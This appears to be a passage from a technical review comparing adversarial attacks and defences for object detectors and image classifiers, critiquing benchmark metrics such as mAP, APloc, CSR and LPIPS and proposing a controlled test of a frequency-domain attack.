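The experiments of Zhang and colleagues contradict NumbOD's result. They took a Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues (not the designers of R-AP) had made robust with a method published in 2025. It starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone, which has already learned to resist perturbations before it becomes part of a detector. The training budget was 8/255, the same as in NumbOD's main experiments. The AP50 for people was:

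| Detector | Clean | Under NumbOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.21 | 12.25 |
| Adversarial training | 95.96 | 93.31 |

Adversarial training restored 81 points under attack, with almost no loss on clean images. Zhou and colleagues had found a change of less than 2.5 points.

Differences in training may explain much of the gap. A backbone that learned its features from clean images may be hard to make robust with brief training on perturbed ones, and an adversarially pre-trained backbone avoids this difficulty. Winter and colleagues compared single attacks with mixtures and found that the attack used to make the training images also matters.

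The newer test was also easier for the detector, with one class instead of 80 and pedestrians who are usually large enough to see clearly. NumbOD left even the ordinary detector with an AP50 of 12.25, whereas it left Faster R-CNN with an mAP50 of 0.38 in the original NumbOD test on COCO. Zhang and colleagues may also have run the attack at a weaker setting, but they don't report its number of steps or its budget.

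The trained detector kept 97% of its clean score, which is surprisingly high compared with the 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' trained classifier kept under white-box PGD. The detector should therefore be tested harder, with more attack steps, several random starts and photographs from COCO. The evidence so far suggests that NumbOD defeats detectors with little or no protection, but not a detector properly trained for the attack's perturbation budget.

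### Two domains, or one strong attack?

An attack may survive a weak defence because it is strong overall rather than because of its frequency term. To test whether the frequency term helps, one would have to run NumbOD with and without it against the same defence, but Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on undefended detectors.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LGP, an attack with no frequency term, which allows a rougher comparison. They tested NumbOD and LGP on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, alone and with each of eight additional defences. AP50 was on average 0.7 points lower under NumbOD than under LGP, but with FD-JPEG, the JPEG-based defence, it was 0.2 points higher. If controlling the frequency content helped a perturbation survive compression, NumbOD should have lowered AP50 more than LGP when FD-JPEG was used.

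NumbOD and LGP also differ in their losses and in how they choose candidate boxes, so the frequency term is only one possible cause of any difference in their scores. The scores are close to each other and to the clean scores, so neither attack did much damage. Still, the scores provide no evidence that using two domains helps an attack survive.

A more informative experiment would use an ordinary detector and a smaller budget, so that the attack leaves an mAP50 of perhaps 20 to 30. The tester would compute δ with the frequency term, without it, and with its sign reversed to favour LL, then apply JPEG compression at several quality settings, blur the images by several widths and resize them to a range of sizes. If the ordinary NumbOD were the least effective attack after blurring and the reversed version the most effective, frequency would matter, but in the opposite direction to the one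 its designers chose.

### Spectral decomposition against patches and clothing

Adversarial training for a budget of 8/255 offers much less protection against patches and printed clothing, which can change pixels by any amount. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) for these attacks. It looks for areas in which the wavelet coefficients are unusually large and blurs them:

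1. Convert the image to greyscale and apply the Haar transform up to three times, each time to the previous LL subband.
2. At each position and level, combine the LH, HL and HH coefficients into one strength, the square root of the sum of their squares. Average it over a neighbourhood of 3×3 values.
3. Mark every area where the strength exceeds a threshold, 0.17 at the first level and twice as much at each further one.
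4. Blur the marked areas of the original image and run the detector.

ASD does this with one, two and three levels, runs the detector on each result and on the unfiltered image, and merges all the boxes with non-maximum suppression. Using several levels is meant to handle people who appear at different sizes.

NumbOD can't trigger this defence by itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perturbation within a budget ε has a strength of at most 2ε at the first level, and that this limit doubles at each further level. For ε = 8/255, the first-level limit is 0.063, well below the threshold of 0.17. The threshold also doubles at each level, so the limit always stays below it. Without any contribution from the image's own texture, a perturbation would need a budget of about 22 grey levels to reach the threshold. Consistent with this, ASD alone raised the ordinary detector's AP50 under NumbOD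 only from 12.25 to 18.49.

Zhang and colleagues combine ASD, which handles strong patterns, with adversarial training, which handles faint ones. They tested ASD with three adaptive attacks. The first computes gradients through the blurring as well as the detector. The second adds a penalty on large wavelet coefficients to help keep the patch below the threshold. The third restricts the patch to greys within about 22 levels of the middle, so that its coefficients can't exceed the threshold.

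In tests with patches held in front of a person, the grey-range attack was the most effective against ASD alone, reducing AP50 to 58.78. When adversarial training was added, AP50 under the same attack was 92.71, and the penalty attack became the most effective, with an AP50 of 88.00. This supports the view that the two defences complement each other, since a patch faint enough to escape ASD was too weak to fool the adversarially trained detector.

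The combined defence helped against all four physical attacks in the study, though to different degrees. These are the AP50 values under adaptive attack for Faster R-CNN:

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With the best rival defence | With ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (a flat patch) | 55.46 | 82.13 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt (a patch on a shirt) | 9.59 | 41.96 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture (a repeated clothing pattern) | 29.08 | 44.63 | 70.08 |
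| AdvCaT (a camouflage pattern) | 39.59 | 44.10 | 54.64 |

Camouflage remained the hardest case, probably because its restricted colours keep the wavelet coefficients small. On YOLOv8, ASD averaged 57.81, which is 10.15 points above adversarial training alone and 4.67 above LGS's 53.14. LGS is an older filter that was also combined with adversarial training. The paper claims the 10.15 points as its average advantage over previous defences.

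ASD appeared much weaker under adaptive testing. Without adversarial training, it kept an AP50 of 85.94 in videos of people wearing AdvTexture clothes made to fool an undefended detector. The score was 15.86 in computer-rendered scenes where the attacker took ASD into account. Some of that gap comes from the change of setting, but the first result alone would have given a false sense of safety.

The way ASD merges its results may also leave it vulnerable to false detections. An attacker has to fool the detector on all four versions of the image to hide a person, but fooling it on one may be enough to create a false person, because non-maximum suppression keeps a box that overlaps no higher-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on attacks that hide people, so attacks that create false ones still need testing. ASD also increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on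 their hardware, a serious delay for a detector in a car.

### Routing each attack to its own filter

TaFD (threat-aware frequency decoupling), which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, addresses a different problem in image classifiers. Training a model to resist pixel perturbations can make it less resistant to colour changes, and vice versa. TaFD uses a small network to predict which of six attack groups an image belongs to. The groups come from clustering the attacks by their spectra. The main classifier then weights the frequencies of its features with a mask for the predicted group and sends them to a branch trained on that group.

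The following accuracies are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The average covers two kinds of pixel-bounded attack and five colour attacks, of which ACE is one:

| Defence | Clean images | L∞ attack, 8/255 | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all attacks together | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP, an earlier joint method | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
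| TaFD without frequency masks | 75.0% | 15.1% | 34.1% | 29.4% |

TaFD has the best average accuracy, but it still fails on 86% of images under the L∞ attack. Its frequency masks add 2.5 points to the average but slightly reduce accuracy against the L∞ attack, so most of the gain over ordinary joint training doesn't depend on frequency. Separate branches for different attacks seem to help whether or not the network splits the spectrum.

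Xie and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that tried to cause a wrong label and mislead the router about the type of attack at the same time. For the L∞ attack, routing accuracy fell almost to zero, but the classifier made no more errors than before. They offer two reasons. The attacker has to change the perturbation's spectrum to mislead the router, which may make the perturbation less harmful, and the two aims pull the gradient in different directions.

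If the second reason is right, the test was weaker than it looks. An attacker can ignore the router, so a well-optimized adaptive attack should never do worse than the standard one. In these experiments, accuracy sometimes rose as the attacker put more weight on misleading the router, which suggests that the attack was poorly optimized rather than that the model was safer. A harder test would force the image through each of the six branches in turn, compute the best attack for each, and keep any attack that also makes the real router choose that branch.

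TaFD's router chooses one group for the whole image, and the experiments used one type of attack at a time. A perturbation that combined a smooth colour shift with fine pixel noise would belong partly to two groups, and whichever branch received it would have trained on only one of its parts.

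## Measuring the robustness of a detector

Adversarial training made almost no difference against NumbOD in one paper and restored 81 points of AP50 in another. The two experiments used different images, numbers of classes and training methods, and neither score shows whether the attack hid objects, moved their boxes or changed their labels. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues proposed a common benchmark because they found published attacks and defences almost impossible to compare.

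### What a fall in mAP leaves out

mAP combines every kind of error in one number and gives every class the same weight, however rare. Suppose a test set contains 90 people and 10 dogs, and an attack hides all the dogs. mAP falls from 1 to 0.5, although the detector still finds 90% of the objects. If the attack hides 10 people instead, mAP falls only to 0.94.

Papers don't always compute mAP the same way. Winter and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines mAP as an average over several thresholds, but its score of 58.10 for Faster R-CNN on clean COCO images looks like a result at 0.5 alone. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues measured 50.98 for Faster R-CNN at 0.5 and only 34.74 at 0.75.

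Winter et al. and Nguyen et al. both report the relative fall in mAP, (1 − mAP under attack / clean mAP) × 100%. This makes it easier to compare detectors with different clean scores, but a fall from 80 to 40 and one from 10 to 5 both count as 50%.

### Why success rates differ

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and papers define success to suit their own attacks:

- EBAD changes labels. It succeeds on an image if one chosen object receives the chosen wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
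- DPAttack hides objects with a patch. It succeeds on an image only if the detector returns no boxes at all.
- ShiftAttack moves boxes. It succeeds on an object if no correct box remains but a false detection with the right label still overlaps the object sufficiently.

Suppose a picture shows five cars, and a perturbation hides four of them and makes the detector label the fifth a boat. If the attacker was targeting that car and that label, the success rate is 100% by EBAD's definition and 0% by DPAttack's. Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because papers define them differently.

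False positive rates are also hard to compare between papers, because papers define them differently. Winter and colleagues divide the false detections by all detections, so a detector with eight correct boxes and two false ones has a rate of 20%. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the false positives plus the true negatives, which are non-objects that the detector correctly ignored. An image has no fixed number of empty rectangles, so this rate depends on how many the evaluator counts. With the same two false boxes, counting 98 true negatives gives a rate of 2%, and counting 9,998 gives 0.02%.

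### APloc and CSR

Winter and colleagues add two measures to mAP. APloc is average precision after merging all classes into one, so a well-placed box counts as correct whatever its label. CSR, the classification success ratio, is

CSR = (TP₁ + TP₂ + … + TP_C) / N

where TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both finds and labels correctly, C is the number of classes and N is the number of true objects. For each object, the evaluator takes the highest-scoring box that overlaps it enough and checks the label.

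Consider ten objects that a detector finds and labels perfectly before any attack:

| Attack | APloc | CSR | Correct labels among the objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Hides four objects | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Relabels four objects | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6 of 10 |
| Adds ten false boxes with higher scores | 0.33 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 |

CSR falls whenever the detector misses an object, because a missed object stays in the denominator and can't enter the numerator. Winter and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe CSR as independent of localization failures. Hiding four objects gives the same CSR as relabelling four, and only APloc distinguishes the two attacks.

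The ratio in the last column measures labeling separately from detection, because it leaves out missed objects. But if an attack hides all but one object and the detector labels that one correctly, the ratio is still 1 of 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the number of objects found.

mAP couldn't reliably separate the first two attacks either. Let the ten objects be five cars and five people, and let the attack affect two of each. If it hides them, mAP is 0.6. If it swaps their labels, each class has three correct boxes and two false ones. mAP is again 0.6 if the false boxes have the lowest scores, but drops to 0.29 if they have the highest.

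Missed and misplaced objects lower APloc, but so do false boxes, even when the detector finds every object, as the last row of the table shows. Relabelling can lower it too. Non-maximum suppression usually runs separately for each class, so a detector may put both a "car" box and a "truck" box on one vehicle. After merging the classes, the evaluator counts one of them as a false detection.

### Four attacks and seven detectors

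Winter and colleagues included only digital attacks that perturb the whole image and have public code:

- **OSFD** (2024) weakens the features that matter most for an object and strengthens those around it. It can cause any kind of error.
- **EBAD** (2023) combines several surrogate models to change labels. It adjusts their weights by querying a "victim" model for its loss.
- **CAA** (2022) also changes labels, and uses the context of an object, such as which objects usually appear together.
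- **PhantomSponges** (2023) adds one universal perturbation that creates false objects. They overload non-maximum suppression and slow the detector down.

None of the four attacks in the benchmark has a frequency term, so the benchmark can't show whether such a term helps. It also has no attack designed only to hide objects, because none of the recent ones had public code. Winter and colleagues left out AFOG, whose effect largely disappeared after resizing.

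Winter and colleagues tested the seven detectors, all trained on COCO, on the VOC 2007 test images. The next table shows the relative fall in mAP, in per cent. EBAD and CAA had full access to both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. For OSFD, the heading shows the detector on which the attacker computed the perturbation.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
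|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
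| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transfers far better than EBAD or CAA. Its perturbations, computed on YOLOv3, cut YOLOX's mAP by 84.3% but DINO's by only 27.3%. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors. Their results support this for DINO but not for transformers in general. DETR, also a transformer detector, lost 89.5% of its mAP to OSFD with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. Mask R-CNN, which has a Swin transformer backbone in this study, lost 85.5%. Even DINO lost 40.2% when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN, perhaps because both have a Swin backbone. The paper's discussion gives only the lower figure of 27.3%. DINO combines a large backbone with a newer detector design, so its robustness could come from either.

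On YOLOv3, the separate scores show different kinds of damage behind similar values of mAP:

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

CAA and OSFD reduce mAP to nearly the same level, but APloc is seven times higher under CAA than under OSFD. EBAD mostly changes labels, as intended, and lowers CSR much more than APloc.

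Under OSFD, the detector still found and correctly labelled 25.6% of the objects. If it had reported only those detections, APloc would have been at least 25.6. The actual value of 5.2 means that false detections outranked many of the correct ones. An operator who sees only APloc might wrongly conclude that the detector missed almost every object.

PhantomSponges does little damage by any of these scores, but the attack is partly meant to slow the detector, and none of the scores measures time.

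The preprint gives identical APloc and CSR results for Mask R-CNN and FCOS. These results match FCOS's mAP results much better than Mask R-CNN's, so the ones listed for Mask R-CNN are probably a copying error.

### What a pixel bound says about visibility

An attack can always do more damage by changing the image more, so a fair comparison has to include the size of the change. Besides L∞ and total variation (the summed differences between neighbouring pixels), papers use these measures:

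- L2 is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The peak signal-to-noise ratio expresses the same information in decibels.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas in two images. Identical images score 1.
- IW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that gives more weight to areas containing more information.
- LPIPS passes both images through a trained image classifier and measures the distance between the features it extracts. Lower values mean more similar images.

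L∞ and L2 ignore how the changes are arranged, so they can't distinguish a smooth perturbation from a fine one. SSIM can, because it multiplies three factors:

brightness: (2μμ′ + k₁) / (μ² + μ′² + k₁)
contrast: (2σσ′ + k₂) / (σ² + σ′² + k₂)
pattern: (s + k₃) / (σσ′ + k₃)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an area in the original image, μ′ and σ′ are those of the same area in the perturbed image, s is the covariance between the two versions of the area, and the constants prevent division by zero.

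Take two perturbations that change every pixel by 8 grey levels, one uniform and one a checkerboard. Add them to a patch of plain sky and a patch of grass, both with a mean of 120. The sky has no texture, and the grass has a standard deviation of 40. With the usual constants, and assuming that the checkerboard doesn't line up with the blades of grass, the scores are:

| Perturbation | L∞ | Signal-to-noise ratio | SSIM on sky | SSIM on grass |
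|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, +8 everywhere | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Checkerboard, +8 and −8 | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | 0.98 |

The pixel measures are the same in both rows. SSIM drops by half when the checkerboard is on plain sky but barely changes when it is on grass, where the texture masks it. On the sky, the checkerboard would raise total variation by 22.6 per pixel, while the uniform change would not raise it at all.

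SSIM isn't a perfect model of human vision either, because it doesn't account for viewing distance. From far enough away, a one-pixel checkerboard blends into a uniform grey, while a low-frequency wave of the same strength may still show as bands. A low-frequency attack and a high-frequency attack with the same budget of 8 can therefore be quite different in visibility.

NumbOD's designers describe it as highly stealthy. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, they report IW-SSIM distances of 0.17 for NumbOD, 0.18 for PGD and 0.16 for FGSM. They multiplied these values by 100, so the actual difference between NumbOD and PGD is 0.0001, which anyone is very unlikely to see.

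### The benchmark's measure of visibility

Papers also use ε for different quantities. In EBAD, it is the limit on the finished perturbation, but in CAA it limits only each step. In PhantomSponges it relates to L2, and OSFD with ε = 5 produces changes of up to 7. Winter and colleagues therefore measured the finished images:

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
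| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

OSFD has the lowest L∞, but its LPIPS is 0.19 (0.20 in the paper's appendix), nearly double EBAD's 0.11 at ε = 10. CAA at ε = 10 changes some pixels by 44 levels, yet has a lower LPIPS than OSFD. Winter and colleagues conclude that L∞ is a poor guide to visibility and that L2 follows LPIPS more closely. The only exception in the table is PhantomSponges, which has a higher L2 than CAA at ε = 30 but a lower LPIPS.

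Some of the L2 distance reported for OSFD must come from resizing, which blurs or sharpens details. OSFD enlarges or shrinks the image during the attack. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at that size, but measured L2, SSIM and LPIPS after resizing the image back. A typical VOC photograph of 500×375 pixels has 562,500 values, so changing each by at most 7 gives an L2 distance of at most 7 × √562,500, or 5,250. The reported distance is 8,256. Resizing may also have raised LPIPS, and measuring LPIPS on unperturbed images resized in the same way would show by how much.

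Another reason LPIPS may overstate how visible OSFD's changes are is that OSFD distorts features inside a network, and LPIPS measures distances between such features. LPIPS takes its features from a classifier that is not the network under attack, but OSFD transfers well to other networks, so it may distort those features too.

Winter and colleagues suggest, from looking at examples, that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly noticeable and that those above 0.3 leave visible traces. They didn't test this on a group of viewers. LPIPS also varies widely between images. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so a set of images with a low average can still include many with obvious changes.

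### The same attack in different code

Even a comparison with the same detector, budget and metric can mislead if the code differs. Winter and colleagues computed TOG perturbations on the YOLOv3 implementation that came with the attack. They then showed the images to a second YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors:

| Version of TOG | mAP on the original YOLOv3 (clean 78.72) | mAP on MMDetection's YOLOv3 (clean 75.84) |
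|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack reduced one YOLOv3 model's score to nearly zero but left the other with a score of 59.47. The two models have the same architecture but different trained parameters, and probably different image preprocessing. An attacker who knows only that a camera uses YOLOv3 therefore has much less than white-box access.

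Reimplementing an attack can change its results too. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented TOG for MMDetection from the published description. With ten steps, a budget of 10/255 and full access to YOLOv3, their untargeted version cut mAP on COCO from 52.8 to 21.7. Winter and colleagues measured a much larger fall on VOC, to 1.88. Part of the gap may come from the difference in test images, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from the originals.

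EBAD shows that running an attack with its own code doesn't solve the problem. With a budget of 10 and full access to YOLOv3, it cut mAP by 71% (from 75.8 to 22.0) in tests by Winter and colleagues, but by 22% (from 52.8 to 41.2) in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The datasets differ, and Nguyen and colleagues allowed only ten queries. The gap between the two results is larger than most of the advantages that papers claim for new attacks.

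Comparing attacks after the same number of steps can also be unfair. Nguyen and colleagues ran DPatch, a patch attack, for ten steps, although its designers used 1,000 to 20,000. It lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by only 6.37%. EBAD did slightly more damage after one query than after ten, apparently because its average pixel change shrank from 10 to about 5 in the later steps. A curve of mAP against the number of steps would describe both attacks better than a single point.

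### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues also used the benchmark to study adversarial training. They perturbed the VOC 2007 training images with one or more attacks, fine-tuned YOLOv3 on them for 50 epochs, and tested the result on all four attacks. The percentages below are shares of the training images:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
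|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

OSFD was the best single attack to train on, but it left the detector fairly weak against EBAD at ε = 50. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under that attack from 53.5 to 64.8 and barely lowered it elsewhere. The mixture also helped against CAA, although it contained no CAA images. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern, as its mAP rose from 51.5 to 62.1 under EBAD and fell by 1.6 points under OSFD.

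Winter and colleagues attribute this to the combination of spatial errors (wrong boxes) and semantic errors (wrong labels), but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. CAA also changes labels, yet mixing it with OSFD in the same proportions gave only 58.4 under EBAD at ε = 50. The EBAD mixture had the advantage of containing the attack used in the test, and its perturbations were much larger. Testing a mixture of OSFD and a stronger version of OSFD would help separate the effect of attack strength from that of attack variety.

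They also tried perturbing only some of the training images. With CAA, reducing the share of perturbed images from 100% to 25% recovered 2 points on clean images but lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. They recommend perturbing every image. The case for this is weaker when training on OSFD itself, where perturbing 25% of the images still gave an mAP of 64.1 under OSFD, compared with 69.1 when all were perturbed.

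### Were the attacks aimed at the trained detectors?

A white-box test of a defended detector requires new perturbations, computed on the detector after training. Winter and colleagues say that they tested the trained detectors on the same set of attacks as before, but they do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations. Two features of the results suggest that they reused the old ones.

Fine-tuning on clean images more than doubled mAP under EBAD at ε = 10, from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector's better fit to VOC photographs, but clean training normally gives little protection against a fresh white-box attack. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changed the parameters, so perturbations computed for the old parameters became less effective.

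Some detectors also scored higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. The detector trained on EBAD at ε = 50 scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD at ε = 10. An attacker computing perturbations on that detector could get a lower score by leaving the images unchanged. The scores make sense if the test perturbations were instead generated earlier and resembled the training data.

If so, the experiment measures resistance to known perturbations and to attacks transferred from the untrained detector. That is useful to an operator who keeps the model secret, but robustness could be much lower against an attacker with access to the trained model.

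The training images have a similar limitation, because Winter and colleagues computed them in advance on the original detector. Standard adversarial training computes new perturbations as the model changes, so the model can't memorize a fixed set of patterns. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended this kind of training to detectors, accounting for how the classification and localization losses interact. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) describes each training step of this method as selecting the perturbed images that raise the detector's loss most.

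### A fair test of a combined attack

To find out whether a frequency term improves an attack on detectors, one has to change that term and keep everything else fixed. Most of the parts for such a test exist already:

1. **Versions of the attack.** Run NumbOD without its frequency term, with only the penalty on LL change, with only the reward for HH change, with both, and with the signs reversed so that the term favours LL. Try several weights for the term, because at the published weight it may be too weak to have any effect.
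2. **Budget and steps.** Give every version the same L∞ budget, optimizer and starting noise, and record mAP after 1, 10 and 50 steps. Include budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, since at 8/255 the spatial term alone leaves almost no mAP to remove.
3. **Visibility.** Repeat the comparison at equal LPIPS. If the frequency term makes δ less visible, the attacker can afford a larger budget, and a comparison at equal L∞ would miss that benefit.
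4. **Frequency bands.** Measure the share of δ in each subband after clipping and saving the image. With an orthogonal wavelet, this is the sum of squared coefficients in the subband divided by the sum of squared pixel changes. Without this step, nobody knows whether the term did what its formula asks for.
5. **Tasks and object sizes.** Report APloc, CSR and the share of found objects with correct labels, separately for small, medium and large objects.
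6. **Unseen detectors.** Show the finished images to detectors that played no part in computing them, including a second implementation of the surrogate and a detector as robust as DINO.
7. **Noise controls.** Add random noise with the same budget, and also noise with the same spectrum as δ but a scrambled pattern. If the second kind does as much damage as δ itself, the frequency content alone explains the effect.

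Nguyen and colleagues have already done parts of this for EBAD, testing 26 detectors, using random noise as a control and splitting the results by object size. On older detectors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the relative fall in mAP was 10 to 20 percentage points greater for small objects than for larger ones.

Detectors usually score lower on small objects even before an attack, and a loss of 10 points is a 50% fall from 20 but only a 20% fall from 50. A larger relative fall on small objects therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they suffer more damage. Reporting absolute and relative falls together would avoid this confusion.

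Nguyen and colleagues also found that a detector's resistance to white-box attacks does not reliably predict its resistance to transfer attacks. A YOLOv3 with a small backbone lost 43.38% of its mAP when EBAD attacked it with full access, the largest loss among seven detectors. It lost only 4.41% on average when the perturbations were generated on the other six, the smallest loss. A frequency term could likewise help an attack in one setting but not the other, so the test needs to cover both.

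The amount of computation is manageable. Five versions, three budgets and three random starts make 45 runs. With 500 images per run and 50 steps per image, they need about 1.1 million gradient computations for one surrogate at one weight. Zhou and colleagues needed 250,000 gradient computations to attack a single detector on 5,000 images.
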